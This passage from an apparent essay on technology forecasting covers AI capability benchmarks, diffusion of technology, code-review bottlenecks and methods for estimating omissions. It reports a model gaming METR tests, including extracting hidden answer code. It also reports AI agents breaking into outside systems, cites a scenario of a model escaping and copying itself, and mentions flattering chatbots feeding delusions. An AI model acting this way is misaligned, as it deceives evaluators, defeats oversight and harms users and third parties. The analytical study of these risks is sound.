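METR's time horizon is the measure forecasters most often stretch in this way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the time skilled people take to do it. METR has an AI agent attempt the tasks, then fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to task length. The 50% horizon is the length at which that chance is one half. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always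 failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A forecaster can't tell from the horizon alone which tasks are in which third.

Nearly all of METR's tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and each is self-contained and has a result that a program can score. Most jobs involve other people, knowledge of an existing project and results that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and when people judged their work as a whole. ARC Prize gives a similar warning about ARC-AGI-3, whose games have fixed rules and definite endings.

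The distortion depends on whether AI's horizon on the missing tasks is shorter or grows more slowly. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. Suppose the horizon doubles every four months everywhere, but in some line of work it is a hundred times shorter than in software. A factor of 100 is about 6.6 doublings, so that work would lag by a little over two years. If its horizon doubled only once a year, the gap would keep growing. METR's results in other fields support the more convenient assumption that growth rates are similar, but those are also fields where somebody could build a test.

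The suite also has few tasks long enough to test the most capable models. In January 2026, METR (2026) revised the suite and increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In a progress report the next month, METR (2026) described even the larger suite as nearly saturated. Since May, its tracker has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder. With so few long tasks, the suite can't distinguish a model that can do two days of work from one that can do two weeks of work.

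When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment more often than any other public model METR had tried in the same harness. For instance, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
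|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | |

The lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of about 24, which would be a year and a half of progress if horizons doubled every four months. METR regards none of the three as a robust measurement. It still judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals in software and research, based on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That may well have been a sensible judgement about one model, but forecasters can't use it as independent evidence that the trend has continued.

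## Which omissions distort forecasts of AI deployment?

A forecast of deployment predicts how many people and firms will use AI, how heavily, and what they will get done with it. Even reliable test scores aren't enough to predict any of these. By the same two-part test as for capabilities, many of the omissions that distort such a forecast are complements to AI, such as skills, rules and equipment.

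### Electric motors in factories

The best-known example of missing complements is the electrification of American factories. Thomas Edison opened a power station in Manhattan in 1882, and practical electric motors existed by the 1890s. Yet in 1899 electricity supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American manufacturing, according to a blog post by Cutover, a software company. Similarly, the light bulb dates from 1879, but *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* (2023) notes that only 3% of homes had electric lighting at the turn of the century.

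The economic historian Paul David used this delay to explain why productivity in his own time was growing slowly despite rapid progress in microelectronics, lasers and biotechnology. David (1989) remarked that people in 1900 could have said they saw dynamos "everywhere but in the economic statistics". In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990), he dates the main effect on manufacturing productivity to the early 1920s. By then electricity drove slightly more than half of factory machinery, and Edison's station had been open for about forty years.

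The delay came from how factories were organized. A single steam engine drove every machine through shafts and belts, so owners had to put some machines close to the engine even if the work flowed badly. History News Network describes how owners gained very little when they first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when they rebuilt the factory on one floor, arranged the machines in the order of the work and gave each worker a small motor to start and stop. Workers then made more decisions, so they also needed more training and different contracts.

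A forecaster in 1890 who included the electric motor but left out the new buildings and contracts would have expected the gains decades too early. A later forecaster who extended the slow progress of 1890–1910 would have underestimated the gains of the 1920s, because many of those complements were in place by then.

Economists call the electric motor a general-purpose technology. In *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1992), Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg describe such technologies as ones that many industries use, that have room to keep improving, and whose improvements make research in those industries more productive. They also argue that makers and users each have to guess what the other will develop, and that the difficulty of guessing can slow innovation on both sides. A motor manufacturer who doesn't foresee single-floor factories, for example, has less reason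 to design small motors, so an omission from a forecast can delay a technology as well as make the forecast wrong.

Elhanan Helpman and Trajtenberg's *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* (1994) models the same delay. In the first phase, people invest in complements while output grows slowly or even falls. Growth picks up only in the second phase, once enough complements exist. The model explains the delay but can't be used to predict how long it will last for AI. A firm can install new software without demolishing a building, but retraining staff and rewriting contracts may take as long as they did in 1910.

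### Will AI spread like earlier technologies?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that it will. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) expects AI to transform the economy over decades, and Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference use factory electrification as the analogy. *Lab vs. Life* (2025), a review on the blog Second Thoughts, sets out the four stages in their account:

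1. Invention: researchers find a new method, such as a way of training models.
2. Innovation: companies turn it into products.
3. Adoption: people and firms start to use the products.
4. Diffusion: organisations, laws and habits change to suit them.

Each stage depends on the one before it, but developers also need lessons from later stages to improve earlier ones, and those lessons take time. The review contrasts AlphaZero with Waymo's self-driving cars. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and surpassed every human player after three hours of training. Waymo's cars took about twenty years to develop because the company has to test each version on real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

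*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) argues that many people mistake access for use. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. The earlier essay that the guide explains, *AI as Normal Technology*, cites a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The study estimated that this use raised labour productivity by 0.125–0.875 percentage points, which implies that an hour with AI produced about 25% more than an hour without it (3.5% × 0.25 = 0.875%). Reading the 40% as a share of working hours would overstate use by a factor of between 11 and 80.

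But such figures can change quickly. According to the same guide, use of reasoning models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began to choose the model for the user. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend would have predicted too little use by leaving out a small change in product design.

The most serious objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's view concerns AI that improves itself. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within 2–10 years, after which it would be so capable that claims about what AI can't do would be irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main limits lie outside the AI, so a better technical design won't remove them. Still, they accept that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does improve itself this way.

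The main question is whether a more capable AI can supply its own complements. *Lab vs. Life* suggests that it might, because people had to rearrange work to suit earlier technologies, but a flexible enough AI could adapt to the job as it is. Firms or countries that ignore the usual barriers could also outcompete cautious ones, as Uber did when it disregarded taxi laws. A later reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), disputes the essay's measures of adoption and argues that even slow change could be unlike anything earlier technologies brought.

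Narayanan and Kapoor describe their view as partly a prescription. They want people to stay in control of AI systems, and they expect that control to limit how fast AI spreads. This makes their forecast hard to score. If AI spread quickly because firms dropped human supervision, it would be unclear whether their analysis was wrong or the firms had ignored their advice.

### What happened to the extra code

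Software development is the best place to look for missing complements, because AI is more advanced there than in most work and programmers' tools record each step. Programmers usually submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues can inspect before the changes are added to the main program.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the monthly average rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, slightly more than double.

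That ratio includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared how each developer's output changed after first using an AI tool with how output changed over the same months for coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times at the level of use reached in April 2026. About 12% came as soon as a developer adopted AI, and the rest built up with use, so a study that stopped after a month would have missed most of the gain.

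The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted the tools, put the average effect at 14% and 18%, but neither estimate is statistically significant at the usual level. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows over time. Conditions at the company were also unusually favourable, since it had many new projects and no limits on spending for AI tools. Adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022. The estimate for older repositories was 12%, which could be due to chance.

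Human code review was the complement that ran short. The company's pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and its reviewers by only 1.5, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The company kept up by letting more pull requests bypass human review. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

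Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further, to finished software. For more than 100,000 developers, they combined public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with Microsoft's data on AI use. They matched each adopter of a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many contemporary developers who appeared not to use AI might have been using it privately. The data cover three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting all three.

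| Stage | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, therefore rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines AI output with human effort. They estimate the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace the other, at 0.25, which is low. A simplified version with a single stage and equal weights shows the consequence. If code and human effort both start at 1, then

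output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

| Code | Human effort | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.26 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.51 |

With human effort fixed, even unlimited code raises output by only 26%, but doubling the amount people can review nearly doubles output. A forecast of output will therefore be too high if it omits human review, and too low if it includes review but omits tools that make it faster.

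It isn't clear how far automated review can fill that role. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests in their GitHub data received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that did take place. Skipping review can remove a safeguard as well as a bottleneck. At He and colleagues' company, the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is mildly reassuring, but that measure wouldn't reveal security holes or code that becomes hard to maintain.

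Finished software still needs users. Demirer and colleagues examined four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, and found more new apps but no increase in the new apps' total use during their first three months. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The data don't show which, and they exclude software that firms write for themselves. Releases are also a rough measure of output, since one release may contain much more than another. MIT Sloan's summary that AI had a "muted" effect on shipping code fairly describes the number of releases, but not necessarily their value.

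### Adoption, electricity and demand

Programmers are a poor guide to how fast other people will adopt AI. He and colleagues cite a survey in which more than 70% of developers said they used AI every day in 2026. Among all American firms, the share using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on the same US Census Bureau question, as reported in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). At that pace, half of firms would be using AI after about another four and a half years, but the pace may well change. A count of firms also gives a shop with five employees the same weight as a bank, and doesn't show how much each firm uses AI.

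Forecasts of AI deployment can go wrong by leaving out electricity supply. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that a data centre can be running within two to three years, whereas a new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies. The agency thought grid problems could delay about a fifth of planned data centres. A forecast based only on chip orders could therefore predict too much computing capacity too soon. Assuming that every data centre must wait for the grid could lead to an underestimate, because developers can install their own generators, as xAI did with gas turbines for data centres around Memphis. More efficient chips and models also let the same supply serve more users.

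Forecasts can also underestimate demand. In May 2026, the French technology site Clubic reported that Anthropic's revenue and usage had grown at an annualised rate of about 80 times in the first quarter, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The company had planned capacity for growth of 10 times a year. At those rates, revenue and usage roughly tripled over the quarter (80^¼ ≈ 3.0), while the company had planned for an increase of about 80% (10^¼ ≈ 1.8).

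The company may have known about every important use of its models and still underestimated how much customers would buy, so this isn't necessarily an omission. But He and colleagues' data suggest that a simple forecast of demand could leave out growth in spending per user. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 to $856 per active developer. A forecaster who predicted the number of users correctly but assumed that each would go on spending $42 a month would have underestimated total spending by a factor of about 20.

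Over the same months, pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7 times. The company's spending suggested that it was adopting AI extremely fast, but its output changed much more slowly. A forecaster has to specify whether "deployment" means spending or output, because an omission that distorts a forecast of one may hardly affect a forecast of the other.

### Hazards and protections

Lists of coming technologies usually consist of useful things, but people also make harmful things, such as computer viruses, and things that prevent harm, such as antivirus software. O'Hanlon regretted not stressing a hazard of this kind, the vulnerability of computerised armies.

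According to Narayanan and Kapoor's guide, most observers did not foresee how common AI companions would become, or that flattering chatbots would feed some users' delusions. Many did predict that AI would soon be manipulating elections, which they say had not happened by September 2025. They admit that people, including themselves, had warned of harm to mental health in general, by analogy with social media. This functional description of the hazard was too broad for a company to know what to test for. They also think social effects are harder to predict than technical progress, and report that Kokotajlo conceded his 2021 post had done much worse at predicting social effects.

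In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents under test had broken into the computer systems of outside organisations. AI safety specialists had described much of this hazard in advance. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) discussed systems that pursue a high score in ways their designers never intended. In *AI 2027*, researchers conclude that one of their models could hack into servers and install copies of itself if it ever escaped. The broader forecasts from 2016 gave less warning. None of the 32 tasks in the AI Impacts survey involved breaking into a computer. The AI100 panel said it saw no imminent threat to humankind from AI, but that is a much larger danger than intrusions by agents, which the statement doesn't address.

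Forecasts of danger can leave out protections in the same way. Most American doctors use AI, according to a survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, but that figure includes transcribing notes. Only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion in 2024, so someone who saw only the overall figure could overestimate how often chatbots make diagnoses unchecked. Malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation all discourage careless use. Engineers can also add technical protections, such as monitoring and automatic cut-offs.

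It is harder to show that a forecast omitted a protection than that it omitted a hazard, because a protection that works leaves little evidence. If AI has not manipulated an election, defences may have worked, or the danger may have been small. Crediting protections for every disaster that didn't happen would be as careless as ignoring them.

The table gives the likely direction of each error if the rest of the forecast is sound. Here, an enabler is anything that removes an obstacle to use or creates new demand. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out, so a forecast that leaves out both the reviewers and the tools that help them may still get the date right by luck.

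| What the forecast leaves out | Likely error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An enabler | Too slow | Automated code review, which lets a company accept more code |
| A complement that is not yet in place | Too fast | Factory buildings designed around small electric motors |
| A hazard | Too safe | Flattering chatbots that feed users' delusions |
| A protection | Too dangerous | Liability rules that discourage doctors from relying on chatbots |

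## How can a forecast allow for what it leaves out?

Some remedies for omissions add entries to a list before publication, and others help readers allow for what is still missing. Knowing roughly how much is missing makes both easier to apply, and statisticians can sometimes estimate this from the overlap between separate lists.

### Estimating how many entries are missing

Biologists developed the method to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later catch another batch. If half of the second batch is marked, the first catch was probably about half of the fish in the lake. *No one data source captures all* used the same calculation in Banten, Indonesia, to estimate how many maternal deaths were missing from both of two incomplete records.

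Two panels of forecasters can take the place of the two catches:

estimated total = entries from panel A × entries from panel B ÷ entries on both lists

Suppose panel A names 40 categories of artefact and panel B names 30, with 20 on both lists. Panel A named 20 of panel B's 30, or two thirds. If it also named two thirds of all the categories there are, the total is 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60. The panels named 50 different categories between them, so about 10 are missing.

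Two related estimates work with more than two lists:

- Good–Turing estimate: the chance that the next suggestion will be new = entries named exactly once ÷ all suggestions made.
- Chao's lower bound: the smallest likely number of missing entries = (entries named once)² ÷ (2 × entries named twice).

I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on their problem while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. In *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012), Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier use a version of their estimate to decide which of several experts to ask next, choosing the one most likely to supply something new.

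Kott and Perconti's five sources of military forecasts allow a rough trial. Of their 95 statements (81 after merging), at least 67 came from only one source. The Good–Turing estimate is therefore at least 67 ÷ 95, which means that about seven in ten statements from a similar sixth source would probably be new. At most 14 statements came from exactly two sources, which puts Chao's bound at 67² ÷ 28, or about 160 missing statements (about 130 if adjusted for having only five sources). The figures depend on which statements Kott and Perconti merged, but with so little overlap, the pool was probably far from complete.

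The two-list estimate works only if the panels find categories independently. *Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, a French hospital study, adds that both sources must use the same definition, the population must not change, and researchers must recognise every case that appears in both. Independence is the hardest condition for forecasters to meet, because experts in a field read the same journals and go to the same conferences. In the table's example, the true number of categories is 100, and the panels still name 40 and 30.

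| On both lists | Named by at least one panel | Estimated total | Estimated missing | Actually missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65 | 240 | 175 | 35 |
| 12 | 58 | 100 | 42 | 42 |
| 20 | 50 | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| 24 | 46 | 50 | 4 | 54 |

If the panels are independent, they should share about 12 entries, because panel A names 40% of all categories and so should name 40% of panel B's 30. Panels that think alike share more, which lowers the estimate of how many categories are missing even as the true number rises. Panels that divide the field between them share fewer, which makes the estimate too high. Famous technologies can also inflate the overlap, because two panels will both name fusion power even if they never communicate.

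Epidemiologists have the same trouble with overlapping medical records. *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017* combined all the administrative records into one source, tested the remaining sources for dependence and chose Chao's lower bound. In the simulations in *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology*, no method was unbiased in every scenario, but almost all came closer to the true total than a count of distinct cases did. In the most complex scenario, the four best methods estimated 75–82% of the true total. Forecasters could similarly merge panels whose members work together and present the resulting estimate as a minimum.

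No version of the method can count ideas that nobody is able to have. Two panels in 1937 could not have named the laser, so the overlap between their lists could not have accounted for it. The estimate also includes technologies that panels might suggest but that will never arrive. The method may be more useful after the target date, when two panels could separately list the important technologies that had arrived. The overlap between those lists would give recall a less arbitrary denominator.

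Examples from long-range technology forecasting are hard to find, but people who look for faults also have to allow for what they miss. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026), on undiscovered software defects, cites a review of ten years' research on using overlap in software inspections. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts the Good–Turing estimate to work out how often machine-learning systems will meet conditions that are too rare in their data.

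*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* compares two ways of finding hazards in one health service. In one, staff go through a process step by step and ask how each step could fail. In the other, they work through a set of "what if" questions. Each method found less than half of the hazards that the other found. Of the 12 hazards rated most serious under the step-by-step method, the "what if" method fully matched none and partly matched 5. If the methods were independent, each found less than half of all the hazards, and together they found less than three quarters (1 − ½ × ½). These figures depend on how the hazards were matched, because one broad "what if" hazard, a failure or delay in referring patients, covered similar ground to several narrow ones on the other list.

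### Listing functions before devices

An estimate that ten categories are missing doesn't help anyone name them. Apreda, dell'Orletta and colleagues, who blamed missed medical devices on experts' failure to reason about functions, also suggest a method for reducing such errors. In general, a forecaster can put functions first in four steps:

1. State a job without naming a device, such as "detect an aircraft before anyone can see it".
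2. List the physical effects that might do the job: sound, heat, light, radio waves.
3. Search for a patent, paper or experiment that uses each effect, however crude.
4. Only then list devices, and ask what would have to improve before each became useful.

In 1937, the entry for radio waves could have led the committee to Hülsmeyer's ship detector and so to radar. If the job had been to amplify a weak electrical signal, a search under "solid materials" could have turned up Lilienfeld's transistor patent. These examples are easy to choose in hindsight, but a committee that considered 100 jobs and six physical effects for each would have had to investigate 600 combinations, most of them fruitless. The procedure will probably raise recall but lower precision, unless the forecaster ranks the results.

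The hazard study is a reason for caution because a systematic search through every step of a process still missed more than half of what another method found.

### Widening the search

The National Research Council's committee wanted forecasters to look for technologies that people rarely mention. It said an important technology might be overlooked because experts don't appreciate how much it could change, as with the jet engine, or because its market isn't obvious, as with the World Wide Web. The committee recommended including younger researchers and entrepreneurs, and foreign participants working in their own languages. It also suggested collecting ideas from blogs, games and science fiction. Organisers could then compare the answers of different age groups to see whether the younger participants had changed the list of technologies.

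Seniority may be a poor basis for choosing experts. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* (2022), a chapter on decisions in conservation, reports that speciality, age and years of experience are unreliable guides to the quality of an expert's judgements. That research concerns estimates, however, and people who estimate well may not be good at thinking of what a forecast leaves out. The chapter also warns that people in a group may keep quiet about a view they believe is correct, to protect their reputation, so organisers should probably collect suggestions privately before any discussion.

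A wider panel's list still goes out of date. Horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of change, can correct the list if organisers repeat it often enough. A committee that revised the 1937 list in early 1939 could have added nuclear fission, more than three years before the first reactor. That would have given readers less warning than a complete list in 1937, but much more than an unrevised one.

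*Horizon Scanning for Medical Technologies* calls the two main failures of a search "noise" (irrelevant results) and "silence" (relevant material the search misses). Searching more sources should reduce silence, but it also produces more noise to sift through. *Past speculations of the future*, a review of health-technology forecasting, cites advice that consulting experts is not enough on its own, and found eight studies that had used only that method.

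The National Research Council examined three working systems, and each still had something that narrowed its search:

- Delta Scan, built for the British government, turned the views of more than 250 experts into 100 papers about the next fifty years. The committee found the forecast insightful but "not particularly surprising", because it kept mostly to well-understood technologies.
- TechCast asked about 100 experts from around the world to predict when technologies would arrive, and updated its forecasts with every answer. But its administrators chose the topics, so the experts mainly refined entries that somebody else had selected.
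- X2 let experts add their own observations, and also used workshops and online games. By November 2008 it had collected 697 observations, but more than half came from American experts, and every workshop was in English.

The committee judged these systems against its own idea of a good system, not against later events. Its findings therefore show how a broad search can still be narrow, but not how many omissions each system avoided.

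Language models could make part of the search much faster. *Technology Foresight for Public Funding of Innovation* (Dannemand Andersen, Bevolo, Ilevbare and colleagues, 2023) suggests using them to find gaps in knowledge and new areas of research in large amounts of text. It recommends pilot projects and says the models should supplement human judgement, not replace it. A forecaster could ask a model which technologies a physician, a shipowner or a farmer would add, and get several hundred suggestions in a few minutes.

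However, developers train different models on much of the same text. The models' lists may overlap for that reason, which would make the number of missing entries look too small. It's also hard to test how well models find omissions. A current model's training data already includes developments that the AI100 panel left out in 2016. Researchers would need a model whose data ended before the forecast, and would then have to compare its list and a human panel's with the same later developments. Asking judges whether the model's ideas seem original is much easier, but an original idea may never become a technology.

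### Briefing forecasters on outside factors

Specialists may know a technology well and still forget the laws, prices and habits that affect its use. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) proposes combining, over several rounds, the judgements of technical experts with those of people who understand adoption and public policy. In a pilot study, forecasters who were briefed on policy, economic and social factors gave wider ranges than those who received no help.

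Forecasters can often improve a forecast by widening its range. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* reports that ranges meant to have a 90% chance of containing the answer typically contain it half the time or less. In energy, *Comparing expert elicitation and model based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* finds that experts generally give narrower ranges for 2030 costs than statistical models do. When the researchers tested older forecasts against actual 2019 costs, the models did better than the experts, but every method underestimated progress in almost all technologies.

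A range can also be too wide, so a change in width does not show whether a briefing made the forecast better. One common score for a 90% range, where lower is better, is

score = width of the range + 20 × distance by which the answer falls outside it

Suppose one forecaster expects electricity from a new source to cost $40–60 per unit and another expects $30–80. Each range is scored by its width plus 20 times the distance by which the actual cost falls outside it, and lower scores are better. If the cost turns out to be $50, the narrow range scores 20 and the wide one 50. If it turns out to be $25, the narrow range scores 20 + 20 × 15 = 320 and the wide one 50 + 20 × 5 = 150. To learn whether briefings help, researchers would have to wait for the real costs or use questions whose answers they already know.

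Discussion can also widen experts' ranges. In *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts*, 14 experts estimated risks to bays in New Zealand before and after a workshop. On average, their ranges widened for all four subjects, most for biodiversity. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of answering the same questions twice.

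When a forecast leaves something out, adding the missing factor helps more than widening the range of an existing estimate. For example, a briefing on electricity supply might prompt someone forecasting AI deployment to add transmission lines as a complement, which would improve the forecast more than a wider range for the number of data centres. The briefing can do this only if its writer has thought of that complement.

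### Choosing better questions

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to extreme risks, because feedback is slow and short-term signs of the long-run outcome are hard to identify. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find such signs for AI risk using conditional trees. An interviewer asks an expert how likely a distant outcome is, then which nearer event would change that probability most. The expert estimates how likely the event is, and how likely the outcome would be with and without it. Each answer forms a branch from which the interviewer can repeat the process.

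Suppose an expert thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe before 2100. The table compares two invented questions about the next five years. The last column shows the average squared change in the expert's probability of catastrophe once the answer is known, with each answer weighted by how likely it is.

| Question | Chance of "yes" | Risk if "yes" | Risk if "no" | Average squared change |
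|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 30% | 5% | 0.0100 |
| B | 50% | 11% | 9% | 0.0001 |

Both questions are consistent with an overall risk of 10%, but by this measure question A is 100 times as informative. A platform that chose questions only for their popularity could easily spend its members' time on B.

Conditional trees can reduce omissions because experts have to propose events, and comparing several experts' trees may reveal an event that only one of them considered. But every tree consists of events that somebody could name, and the "no" branch contains all the others. The calculation also measures how much experts think an event would change their minds, so if they misunderstand the route to a catastrophe, the question that scores as most informative may be about the wrong event.

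A simpler exercise is the premortem, in which people imagine that a project has failed and explain why. Forecasters could imagine that it is 2046 and that their list missed the most important technology of the past twenty years, then try to name it. *Joy Leads to Overconfidence, and a Simple Countermeasure* (2015) found no published test of the premortem's effectiveness. There is better evidence for a related exercise. In a 1980 experiment described in *Improving the Reliability of Judgements*, people judged their own confidence more accurately after giving reasons why their answers might be wrong.

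Experts may also do better with questions closer to what they know. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and colleagues for forecasting costs without asking experts to predict them. Experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much customisation it needs. The researchers use these ratings and the record of similar technologies to estimate how quickly the technology's cost will fall as production grows. In tests on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped 83–100% with actual costs. Better cost forecasts could prevent omissions caused by outdated price assumptions, but these three technologies are a favourable sample because companies actually built them.

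### Leaving room for something else

A forecaster can also reserve some probability for "something else". In the earlier lorry example, reserving 20% would lower the probability of batteries from 50% to 40%, and of hydrogen and overhead wires from 25% to 20% each. It is probably best to set the reserve before considering the named technologies in detail, because the fault-tree experiments found that people leave too little for causes they are not shown.

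This works when only one outcome can occur. But any number of the technologies on a forecaster's list may arrive, so the forecaster would do better to state how many important ones the list will probably miss.

The usual objection is that a large catch-all makes a forecast uninformative. Someone who gives "something else" 90% can hardly be surprised, and readers learn almost nothing. But a moderate reserve preserves most of the information. Batteries are still twice as likely as hydrogen in the revised forecast, and a suitable score will penalise a reserve that is too large. A common one is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happens, with lower scores being better. Compare reserves of 2% and 20%, with the rest divided among the named technologies in the same proportions:

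| Outcome | Effect of choosing 20% instead of 2% |
|---|---|
| A named technology wins | Score is worse by 0.20 |
| Something else wins | Score is better by 2.30 |

The larger reserve therefore does better on average if something unlisted wins more than about 8% of the time, but the real rate is hard to know. Engineers face a similar problem when they multiply the calculated amount of concrete by a safety factor of 3 or even 8. *Joy Leads to Overconfidence* mentions this practice and the extra time that managers add to schedules, but found no published tests of how well either works against overconfidence.

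A decision-maker can sometimes avoid depending on the size of the catch-all. Ascher (2005), in *Forecasting for Environmental Decision Making*, says that forecasts should convey how uncertain they are, and in what way, so that users can hedge. For example, a port could leave part of its lorry depot free for other equipment instead of filling the whole site with battery chargers.

| Port's choice | Value if batteries win | Value if anything else wins |
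|---|---|---|
| Chargers everywhere | 100 | 10 |
| Part of the site left free | 80 | 60 |

If *p* is the chance that batteries win, the first choice is worth 10 + 90*p* on average and the second, leaving space, is worth 60 + 20*p*. Leaving space is better unless *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%. The port doesn't need to know whether the alternative will be hydrogen, overhead wires or something missing from the list. Grouping the alternatives as "something else" inflated the estimate for batteries to 67%, but even that would not change the port's decision.

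In this example, flexibility loses the port 20 points if batteries win. It also protects only against surprises that the spare capacity can handle, and free land would not help if goods stopped travelling by lorry. In AI policy, a rule that companies must report serious incidents could cover both chatbots that feed delusions and agents that break into computers, even if the rule mentioned neither. But reports arrive only after an incident, so somebody would still need to anticipate any harm that is severe the first time it happens.
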